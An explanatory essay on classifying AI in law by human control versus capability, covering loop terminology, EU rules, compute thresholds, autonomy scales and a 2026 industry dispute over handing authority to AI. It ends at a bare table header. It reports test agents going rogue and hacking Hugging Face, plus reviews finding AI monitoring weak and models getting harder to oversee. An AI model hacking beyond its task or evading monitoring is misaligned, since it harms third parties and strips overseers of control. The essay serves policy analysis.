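# Human control as a basis for classifying AI in law and policy

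## Capability, autonomy and human control

One of the main ways that laws and policies on artificial intelligence (AI) classify systems is by how much control a person keeps over what they do. A simple program that makes decisions on its own can therefore fall under a stricter rule than a far more capable one that only advises people. European Union data protection law has a rule of this kind for decisions about people. The standard levels of driving automation rest on a similar idea, as do many proposals for limits on autonomous weapons.

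Many writers discussing these rules use the terms "capability", "autonomy", "control" and "oversight" loosely. A single example is enough to distinguish them.

### One model, three ways to send a letter

Suppose a city's parking office uses a language model, which is software that generates text from written instructions, to answer residents who want a permit. The model could draft each reply for a clerk to correct and send. It could also write and address the email, with the software holding the message until a clerk approves it. Or the office could connect the model to its email account, so that the model answers each request as it arrives, without a clerk asking for the reply or reading it first.

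The model is the same in every case, with the same test scores and the same knowledge of parking regulations. *Capability* is what a system is able to do. Developers measure it with tests or estimate it from the computing power used in training, and neither figure changes when the office changes how it handles mail. *Autonomy* is how far a system acts without human involvement in a given use, and the office raises it by giving the system permission to send mail. *Mind the Gap* (2026), an article on the law of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of several steps with tools such as a browser or a mail account), locates autonomy in standing instructions, access permissions, the sealed-off environments in which software runs, and the code that links an agent's steps.

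A highly autonomous AI system is not necessarily highly capable. Ordinary technology is enough for a system to send letters without being asked. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but could not reliably detect when a task was beyond their abilities.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision and show that the same system can be given very different amounts of it. In their example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, its tools, the computer and the request stay constant, and only the user's role varies. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user plans the research and opens the browser, while the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand. At a middle level, the agent draws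 up the plan and carries it out, stopping to ask which literature deserves a closer look. At the highest, the user can follow the work in an activity log but can intervene only by shutting the agent down. They also describe an agent with little capability but high autonomy, whose only tool is a calculator and which runs calculations in the background all day without supervision.

Workplaces have long distinguished between ability and permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an employee may be able to do a task and still need a manager's approval first. Its framework, written for the oil company ExxonMobil, gives each AI agent one rating for what it can do and another for what it may do. The permission rating cannot exceed the capability rating. Within that limit, it depends on the harm a mistake could cause, whether anyone could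 reverse the mistake, and who would answer for it.

Capability and autonomy are separable but related, and usage in the field blurs the distinction further. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers test agents, describes autonomy as an *ability* to operate without human intervention and finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. When a technical paper calls a system "highly autonomous", readers may need to check whether it means that the system could work alone or that someone has allowed it to.

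*Human control* is a person's actual power to decide, change, stop or reverse what a system does. It usually shrinks as autonomy grows, but it also depends on whether an action can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the design of the workflow, which determines whether a person must approve an action, from the nature of the action, which determines whether it is reversible. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent's change to a code repository, which programmers can roll back, with a command that an industrial chemical plant has already carried out, which nobody can. In the parking office, a clerk who watches the outbox and can halt it controls whether the next letter goes out, but cannot reverse one already sent.

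*Human oversight* is the people, tools and procedures that are supposed to give a person this power. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation has to assign somebody to monitor the system and intervene when risks appear. Intervening requires the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the means to act on it. If the clerk has an approval button, but also nine hundred letters to get through before lunch and no access to the applicants' files, the office has oversight in the sense that it can point to a person and a procedure, but the clerk's control is only nominal. Gaube and colleagues warn that people can end up responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so.

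"Control" also has an engineering sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. Unlike laws about human control, this definition does not require a human to do the monitoring.

### In, on and out of the loop

The most common shorthand for degrees of control is the position of a human relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts. The phrase "human in the loop" is now so widely used that it covers very different situations. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that computer scientists apply it both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

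The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* uses the term "autonomy" more tidily. Its scale of "action autonomy", which Lassiter and Bent tabulate, has four degrees, and the parking office can illustrate all of them. Two of the degrees cover sending without being asked, and they differ in whether anyone is in a position to interrupt.

| What happens to the letter | Loop term | OECD degree of action autonomy |
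|---|---|---|
| The model drafts it; the clerk decides what to do with the draft | Human support | None |
| The software holds it until the clerk approves | Human in the loop | Low |
| The model sends it unless a watching clerk steps in | Human on the loop | Medium |
| The model sends it, and nobody is able to step in | Human out of the loop | High |

Baum and Laux replace the spatial image with a test of cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without them. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but they can prevent, change or override it. For example, if letters pile up while the clerk is at lunch, the clerk is in the loop, but if letters still go out, the clerk is either on the loop or outside it.

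This difference is easy to miss on a finely graded scale. Baum and Laux cite a well-known classification of automation in which, at one level, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves and, at the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before going ahead. The step between these levels looks as small as the others, but it reverses the effect of the human not responding, which prevents the action at the first level and allows it at the second.

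The test concerns structure and is blind to diligence. A clerk who approves every letter unread is still in the loop, since no letter leaves without the click. A clerk on the loop who reads everything attentively and finds nothing to correct has changed no letter at all, though a bad one would not have got past. (Baum and Laux count this watchfulness as much of what good oversight consists in. Their causal definitions simply don't measure it.)

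Terms such as "human in the loop" also apply to particular decisions, so a single term may not describe a machine that makes several. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for rerouting and out of the loop for emergency braking.

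Definitions of "on the loop" also differ on timing. Baum and Laux stretch the term to include a reviewer who reads the logs once a week and a person who sets limits on the system in advance and revises them later. The term classically refers to live monitoring, and most legal uses of it make better sense if it is limited to that. Baum and Laux's own criterion is whether someone can intervene before an output takes effect. A supervisor who reads the parking office's outbox every Friday can change next week's letters but reads this week's too late to stop them, so this week's letters had no human on the loop in the classical sense.

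### What brings a system under a rule

A *legal trigger* is a fact that brings a system under a rule, and AI law has three main kinds. A capability trigger depends on what the system can do, which regulators may test or approximate with a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation. A use trigger depends on what people use the system for, such as ranking job applicants or sorting patients by urgency. A control trigger depends on how much control a human keeps over the result. For example, a rule might apply only when no person takes part in a decision.

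A capability trigger puts all the office's arrangements in the same class because they use the same model. A use trigger also puts them in one class, though that class would change if the office stopped writing about parking and started refusing disability benefits. Only a control trigger distinguishes an arrangement in which the model drafts the letter from one in which it sends the letter unasked.

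Choosing which fact to classify AI systems by does not determine what form the classification takes. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier attempts to classify them for governance and finds that these attempts follow three models.

The *switch* is a yes/no test of whether the rules apply to a system. Their example is a definition that the engineering body IEEE published in 2020, which covers computer systems that work at least semi-autonomously, make decisions by independent inference and adapt to their context. A fixed program that only arranges information for a human decision-maker fails the test. They contrast this with a definition from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that includes the "entire political and economic environment" around a system. That definition may be useful in sociology, but it is too broad to determine whether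 the rules cover a given program.

The *ladder* is a set of tiers, usually of risk. The German Data Ethics Commission proposed five tiers based on how likely and how severe the potential harm is. The first tier carries no special measures. The second imposes duties such as transparency or monitoring, the third requires approval before use, the fourth requires a live connection through which authorities can supervise the system continuously, and the fifth is a partial or complete ban.

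The *matrix* classifies a system along several dimensions. The OECD's 2022 framework has four, each with subdivisions: the context of use, the data and input, the AI model, and the task and output. A single scale would miss some differences between systems. For example, healthcare counts as a critical sector, but a hospital's software for recording staff hours is not necessarily a critical system.

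Mökander and colleagues judge each model by whether it fits its purpose, how simple it is to apply and how well it lasts, and they find that no model is best on all three. A switch is easy to remember and explain, but any single line across a continuous spectrum tends to include too much or too little. A ladder adapts well to new technology but requires a risk assessment for every use, and the managers who supply that assessment may have reasons to keep their own projects out of the higher risk levels. A matrix gives regulators the most information, but it takes the most work and its categories go out of date. Legislators can combine the models. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, the EU's general statute on AI, used a switch to define what counted as an AI system and then a ladder to identify the systems that needed extra scrutiny.

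A classification can treat human control as a yes-or-no question of whether a person took part in the decision, as a numbered scale of autonomy, or as one of several dimensions. As an example of the last approach, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that policymakers could distinguish systems by level of autonomy, adaptiveness, domain of operation and scale of impact.

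### Control as a criterion and control as a duty

The law uses human control in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can be a *criterion*, where the degree of control decides which rule applies, or a *duty*, where a rule that applies for some other reason requires somebody to provide oversight.

EU law has prominent examples of human control as a criterion and as a duty. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses it as a criterion. The article concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", so whether it applies depends on whether a human took part. Article 14 of the AI Act makes control a duty by requiring that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. The Act classes systems as high-risk largely because of their use, and human oversight does not change that classification.

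Whether a law treats human control as a criterion for applying a rule or as a duty matters when an organisation adds or removes a person. Suppose a bank's software rejects loan applications by itself, and the bank then assigns an employee to make the final decision. If human control is a criterion, the appointment can take the bank's decisions outside the rule. If it is a duty, the rule still binds the bank, and the appointment counts towards compliance. If the bank later dismisses the employee, the rule applies again under the criterion, while under the duty the bank may be breaking the law.

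The two roles also call for different evidence. Baum and Laux read the wording of Article 22 as concerned with whether a human was present in the chain of decision, so a perfunctory approval could be enough. Article 14 concerns whether the human was effective, which requires preparation and a real ability to intervene. On their account, a well-prepared overseer who is *on* the loop may therefore protect people better than a bored one who is *in* it.

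The roles are not always easy to separate, even within one article. Baum and Laux note that many readers read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. If a law restricts decisions that no human took part in, the obvious way to comply is to involve one, so the criterion works in practice much like a duty.

Many laws openly combine autonomy and human control. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that the AI Act mentions autonomy in its definition of an AI system (Article 3) and human oversight among its requirements (Article 14). Autonomy therefore helps determine whether the Act covers a piece of software, but it is a coarse filter. Under the OECD's similar definition, reprinted in JD Supra's *AI Watch*, AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy", with no minimum. Whether the AI Act classes a system as high-risk then depends mostly on its use, and human control becomes an obligation for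 the developer and user of a high-risk system.

Company policies can also treat human control as both a duty and a criterion. In Zheng and colleagues' framework, control is a duty when reviewers decide how much of it must remain, based on the agent's capability and the task's risks. It becomes a criterion when the resulting level of autonomy determines how strong a justification and what safeguards the project needs.

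## Reasons for drawing lines by control, and the case for capability

Several arguments support classifying systems by human control, even when this subjects a simple script to stricter rules than a very capable model. They do not all support drawing the line in the same place. Most assume that people can keep up with the systems they supervise, and the case for classifying by capability starts from doubts about that assumption.

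### Who answers for a decision

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) gave one of these arguments its name in *The Responsibility Gap*. People ordinarily hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this practice breaks down when a machine keeps learning in use:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they could have foreseen it and acted otherwise.
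2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict how it will behave.
3. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody who is responsible for it.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give these machines up, and doubted that existing ideas of responsibility could close the gap. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) treats the gap as a reason for prohibition. Sparrow imagines an AI-run aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers built it to make its own choices, the commander did not order the attack, and punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death, so it is wrong to send such a weapon into battle.

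Keeping a human in the loop is a direct way to make someone accountable for a decision. A clerk who approves a letter, for example, is answerable for it because he or she could have refused.

The premise about foresight can be challenged because the law often holds people responsible for things they could not predict. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes, and manufacturers pay for defects they did not know about. Similarly, an office that connects an unpredictable model to its email account takes a risk, and it had control over whether to take that risk. This objection is stronger for compensation than for blame. A court can order a company to pay for an accident that nobody foresaw, but it cannot fairly convict a commander of murder for one, which is why Sparrow uses a war crime as his example.

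The argument also applies to fewer systems than it seems to. Matthias's responsibility gap comes from unpredictability as much as from autonomy. A script that refuses every application without a postcode acts alone, but its author knew exactly what it would do and can answer for it. The gap is therefore a reason for strict rules on systems that act alone *and* surprise their makers, but not on every automatic decision. Adding a person does not close the gap if that person could not in practice have acted otherwise. The clerk with nine hundred letters to approve before lunch takes the blame without having had the power to decide differently.

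### Decisions that people owe to one another

Some people hold that humans should make certain decisions, such as sending someone to prison or taking a child from its parents, no matter how well a machine would make them. They argue that anyone subject to such a grave decision is entitled to have their case considered by somebody who can grasp what it means to them, and that a machine can predict outcomes but cannot consider a case in this way.

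This argument rests on a duty that people have to each other, not on accuracy, so better machines do not weaken it. Most other reasons for control are less durable. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) opposes any system that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. The paper declines to put a time limit on this position because, it argues, some of its reasons will not expire. But most of its reasons concern risks, such as deception or social bias, which engineers may reduce.

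In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the worry that machines do not treat people as individuals, and harmful effects on others. Huq argues that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision instead.

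Much of the dispute is about what human decision-makers provide. An official who spends three minutes on a file and pastes in a standard paragraph has not given the applicant much consideration. A public body could also hold a hearing and explain its reasons while leaving the final calculation to software. If the software makes fewer mistakes, requiring a person to decide means that more people wrongly go to prison or miss out on treatment, and the dignity of those people also matters.

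Still, the objection does not defeat the dignity argument in the strongest cases. Many people would feel wronged if a machine sentenced them to life in prison, even if they accepted that its error rate was lower than a judge's. The argument supports a human decision in such cases but does not apply to spam filters. A law that relies on it therefore needs to identify the kind of decision before addressing human control. Article 22 of the GDPR does this by covering only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

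### Mistakes that somebody can still correct

A more practical argument for classifying AI by human control does not depend on a theory of blame or dignity. Every system makes mistakes, and nobody can list them all in advance. A person who can stop the system or reverse its actions can limit the damage from mistakes that nobody foresaw. Some damage is permanent, so the harder an action is to undo, the more control people should keep before it happens.

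This supports a graded line, under which human monitoring may be enough for a change to a code repository, but a command to a chemical plant may need human approval in advance.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies a similar concern to whole societies. People influence economies and states partly through explicit mechanisms such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to do what its citizens want. The paper argues that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible without any sudden takeover, because each weakened institution makes the others harder to defend. If this is right, society could lose the ability to correct its largest mistake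 before noticing it.

Approval by a person is only one way to keep mistakes correctable. A bank can cap the size of automatic payments or delay them for a day. A developer can release a system to a hundred users before a million. Software mistakes can also be quicker to correct than human ones, because one repair can fix every copy, while retraining a thousand clerks takes much longer. Human correction also has to arrive in time. Requiring a driver to approve emergency braking would make the car more dangerous. The argument for requiring human approval is strongest where an action is hard to undo and a person has enough time and knowledge to judge it beforehand. Where the action is irreversible but too fast or complicated for anyone to check, the same reasoning supports restricting the system itself.

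### What a regulator can order and what it can measure

Another argument is that control makes a better legal trigger than capability because it is easier to administer. A useful trigger is a fact that officials can observe and, if necessary, order somebody to change. A system's permissions often meet this test, but its capability often does not.

The claim about permissions follows if autonomy is a design decision, as Feng and colleagues argue. A regulator could order the parking office to switch off automatic sending and check the next day that it had, but no comparable order would make the model worse at writing letters.

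Measuring capability is difficult even for specialists. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities with these tasks and said that it would need to develop more hard ones. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied on trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic as well as the tests. By November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had written in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

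If a legal duty depended on capability, it could therefore rest on a fact that nobody can establish. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR could not reach a firmer conclusion even with extensive non-public data from Anthropic, more than many regulators could expect. The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

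Control can be hard to observe. An office that turns off automatic sending can turn it back on just as quickly, and an inspector who visits once a year may never know. Low autonomy can also depend on capability. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that leaves matters of preference to its user has to recognise when one comes up, and then pause. If it fails to recognise one, it makes the choice itself, whatever autonomy level its documentation gives.

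### How compute thresholds work

Legislators can avoid testing capability by setting a compute threshold instead. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the number of operations used in training with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 10^25 operations, which is the EU's threshold. South Korea and California set theirs ten times higher.

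| Law | Training compute | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | More than 10^26 | Publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
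| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | Identify and reduce risks over the system's life; monitor and respond to safety incidents |

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 computational operations. California counts the computation used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Korea's law has a second set of rules in which human control matters.

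The EU uses compute as a proxy for capability. Its systemic-risk rules cover general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

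Developers like a threshold based on training compute because they can calculate a model's total before training begins. A threshold of 10^26 operations also excludes most small firms, since few can afford that much computing. Using compute avoids the need to agree on which tests matter, and a finished model's total stays the same when a customer changes a setting.

The compute used to train a model is only loosely related to what the model can do. Better data and methods produce the same capability with less compute. Developers can also make a small model more capable by training it on the outputs of a large one. Models that work through a problem at length before answering use additional compute that a training threshold doesn't count.

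AI changes too quickly for any fixed compute threshold to remain a good guide for long. If the training compute needed for some ability fell threefold a year, after two years a developer could reach that ability with a ninth of the compute, well below a threshold set to capture it. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would lead to more and more unremarkable models exceeding the same threshold.

A rule that depends on whether a person approves each decision does not need this kind of updating. The Commission can revise the threshold, which partly addresses the problem if it acts quickly enough.

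### Harm under full control, and control that weakens

Suppose a person asks a model how to make a dangerous pathogen, reads every answer carefully and decides alone what to do next. This person is in the loop at every step, is clearly responsible and could stop at any time, and no machine has made a decision about anybody. A control trigger would therefore put this use in its lightest class, even though the danger comes from the person's intentions and the model's ability to help.

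The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions two hacking incidents involving AI agents. In October 2026, a hacker used agents to break into more than a hundred company websites. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents went rogue and hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Better human control might have prevented the July incident, but requiring the hacker to approve each step would not have protected the companies in October. A rule that applies to models with a strong ability to break into computer systems could cover both.

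Criminal law already deals with hackers, as defenders of control can reply, but it usually applies after the damage is done, whereas a developer can take precautions before release. A developer also knows how much computation it used and what its tests found, but not how thousands of customers will set their permissions. The parking office knows its own permissions, but probably not how much computation went into the model. Capability rules therefore suit the developer and control rules suit the office, which is one reason some schemes use both.

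A deeper objection is that human control may weaken as systems improve. A clerk can check a letter about parking, but ten thousand lines of code or a long mathematical proof is much harder to check, and a reviewer who cannot follow the work can only trust it or block it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that newer models are harder to oversee. If this continues, a law could keep a person in the loop while that person's actual control shrank.

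METR's review of another part of Anthropic's risk report gives this objection some empirical support. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. It argued first that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then made claims about their alignment and about safeguards such as monitoring. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the safeguards and to alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples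 missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters more here than the agreement itself. If risk is low because models cannot yet do certain things, a new model can raise it even if nobody has changed a permission or removed a supervisor. Capability is therefore the thing to watch for catastrophic risk, but METR finds it increasingly hard to measure.

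None of this automatically applies to ordinary decisions. For example, whether a benefits office should let software refuse claims does not depend on whether the software could deceive its developers.

Kulveit and colleagues add an economic version of the objection. As AI becomes more competitive, organisations come under pressure to remove people from their work, and those that resist lose out to their rivals. An engineer may be free to set an agent's autonomy at any level, as Feng and colleagues say, but competition prevents the employer from choosing a level that slows the work. This pressure can also be an argument for legal rules on control, because a firm that voluntarily keeps its reviewers bears a cost that its rivals avoid, whereas a law can impose that cost on every firm in its jurisdiction.

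### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A report from the news outlet Axios prompted the argument. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, who said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems.

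The argument for handing control to AI resembles the usual case for self-driving cars. If the evidence shows that machines drive more safely than people, people should drive less. By the same logic, once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to hand over control would be irrational and perhaps unethical. People who make this argument value human control for its results, so they see no reason to keep it once AI makes better decisions.

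Mills linked this outlook to earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. An essay from 2024 described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. But Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

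Other executives took the opposite side, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised the "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the main force in society. Ball says people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they all think it is good. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson, Ball pointed out that today's AI has caused far less unemployment than believers in the consensus would once have predicted. Ball also conceded that the consensus might prove right if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors.

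Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that people should not give up self-determination to become safer or more efficient. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a dictator might decide faster but that this would not justify giving up self-government. His reply applies the dignity argument to a whole society, and it does not depend on AI making mistakes.

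Amodei's main complaint was that the Axios report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from beginning to end. He opposes the first. For tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, he thought more autonomy would often be desirable and save many lives. But he accepted that companies might need to slow or stop automation that severely disrupts employment, and that people should supervise AI that helps develop its own successors. A follow-up article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its reporting.

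Observers disagreed about how much the reply settled. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and finds more explicit support in statements by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the reply consistent with Amodei's public record and thought the original report uncharitable, since everyone who uses a coding agent already hands it some decisions. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also argues that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building it. Axios'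 *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had acknowledged in September that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

The executives' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. All of them say that people should stay in charge of society, and all of their companies sell systems that do more and more work unaided. They disagree in practice about where to put the limits, which legislators could set using Amodei's distinction. The degree of human control required for tasks would depend on the system's safety record, while the exercise of public authority would require human control however good the system became.

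But governing consists largely of tasks. When a parking office decides who gets a permit, it is performing a task and also exercising public authority over residents. A rule applied to each task separately would also fail to stop the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A city could automate its permits one year, its fines the next and its road budget the year after, each based on a good safety record, without holding a vote on whether AI should govern it.

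## How scales of human control are built

A law that requires more human control in some cases than in others needs a way to rank arrangements by how much control they give people. Engineers have drawn up such rankings since the 1970s. The levels of driving automation are one example, and Kazakhstan's AI law also sorts systems partly by autonomy. Most of these rankings combine the same few questions about a decision: who proposes the options, who chooses, who carries out the choice, who can veto it and for how long, and who is told about it afterwards.

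Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and decides how much to refund. If the amount is under €100, the agent pays it immediately. Larger refunds wait until an employee approves them. An employee can reverse any payment within 24 hours.

For a €60 refund, the agent proposes, chooses and pays. Nobody can veto the payment, but a person can reverse it the next day. For a €400 refund, an employee decides whether to pay, but the agent has already chosen the amount and gathered the evidence for it. The description does not specify who learns about the €60 payment, or when.

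### Ten levels for a single decision

The best-known scale comes from work on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully independent robots were beyond the technology of the time, so the practical options lay between manual control and full automation. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale's levels were a response to the popular idea that a system was either automated or not.

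The list usually circulates in a condensed form, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints. The right-hand column below adds what happens if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
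| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action has already happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action has already happened |
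| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The action has already happened |

The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes, a reversal that Baum and Laux single out. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out.

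Even the order of the levels is open to doubt. At level 3 the person still makes the choice, but if the computer has filtered the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they were, it is unclear whether the person or the computer has more power over the result. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the levels do not form a true ranking. They also point out that the condensed list leaves out much of the original table, which ran to three pages and had separate columns for the human and the computer, with arrows showing which step depended on which. The table divided a decision into requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. It had no separate function for stopping an action, although level 6 relies on the person having time to do so.

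On this scale, the €400 refund is at level 5. The €60 refund is at level 7 if the agent notifies an employee of every payment, and at level 8 if it only keeps a log that employees can open. With only a log, employees may see a payment too late to reverse it. If someone reads the log every Monday, the 24-hour period for reversal will have passed for most of the week's payments.

No level covers reversing an action after it is taken. Level 6 comes closest, but its veto comes before the action. The shop could build a level 6 agent by holding each small refund for 24 hours and paying it unless an employee objected. Employees would have about as long to object as they do under the present design, and the refund would stand if no one objected, as it does now. But if an employee did object, the shop would still have the money, whereas now it has to recover it from a customer who may have spent it.

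### Separate levels for separate functions

The title of the 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", as Johnson and colleagues note. A refund takes several steps, and the agent's share differs from one to the next. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by dividing a task into four functions and giving each its own level:

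1. gathering information
2. analysing it
3. deciding what to do
4. carrying out the decision.

The result is a profile of levels instead of a single number. Designers choose each level first by how it affects the people involved, including their workload and their awareness of what is going on, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious a mistake would be. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do instead of merely replacing it.

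For a €60 refund the agent scores high on all four functions. For a €400 refund only its score for deciding falls, since it still reads the complaint, works out what the shop owes and sends the payment after approval. Unlike the label "level 5", the profile shows that the employee approves the refund based on information the agent gathered and analysed. If the agent left out the customer's four earlier claims for broken vases, the employee would probably approve a fifth. Restoring control over the decision may require changing the first two functions, for example by letting the employee open the full order history.

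Four scores are harder to write into a statute than one, and they still don't cover the reversal, which happens after all four functions are finished. One could treat the reversal as a new decision with its own four scores. If an employee has to notice the bad payment, investigate it and reverse it without help, that decision involves almost no automation.

### The AI's role, from tool to agent

Later scales describe roles in a working relationship instead of the separate steps a computer performs. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out six levels of autonomy and a separate ranking of capability. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a broad range of tasks. The capability ranking runs from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "exceptional" to "superhuman", and applies to both narrow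 and general systems.

| Level | Role of the AI | Division of work | Example | Capability likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
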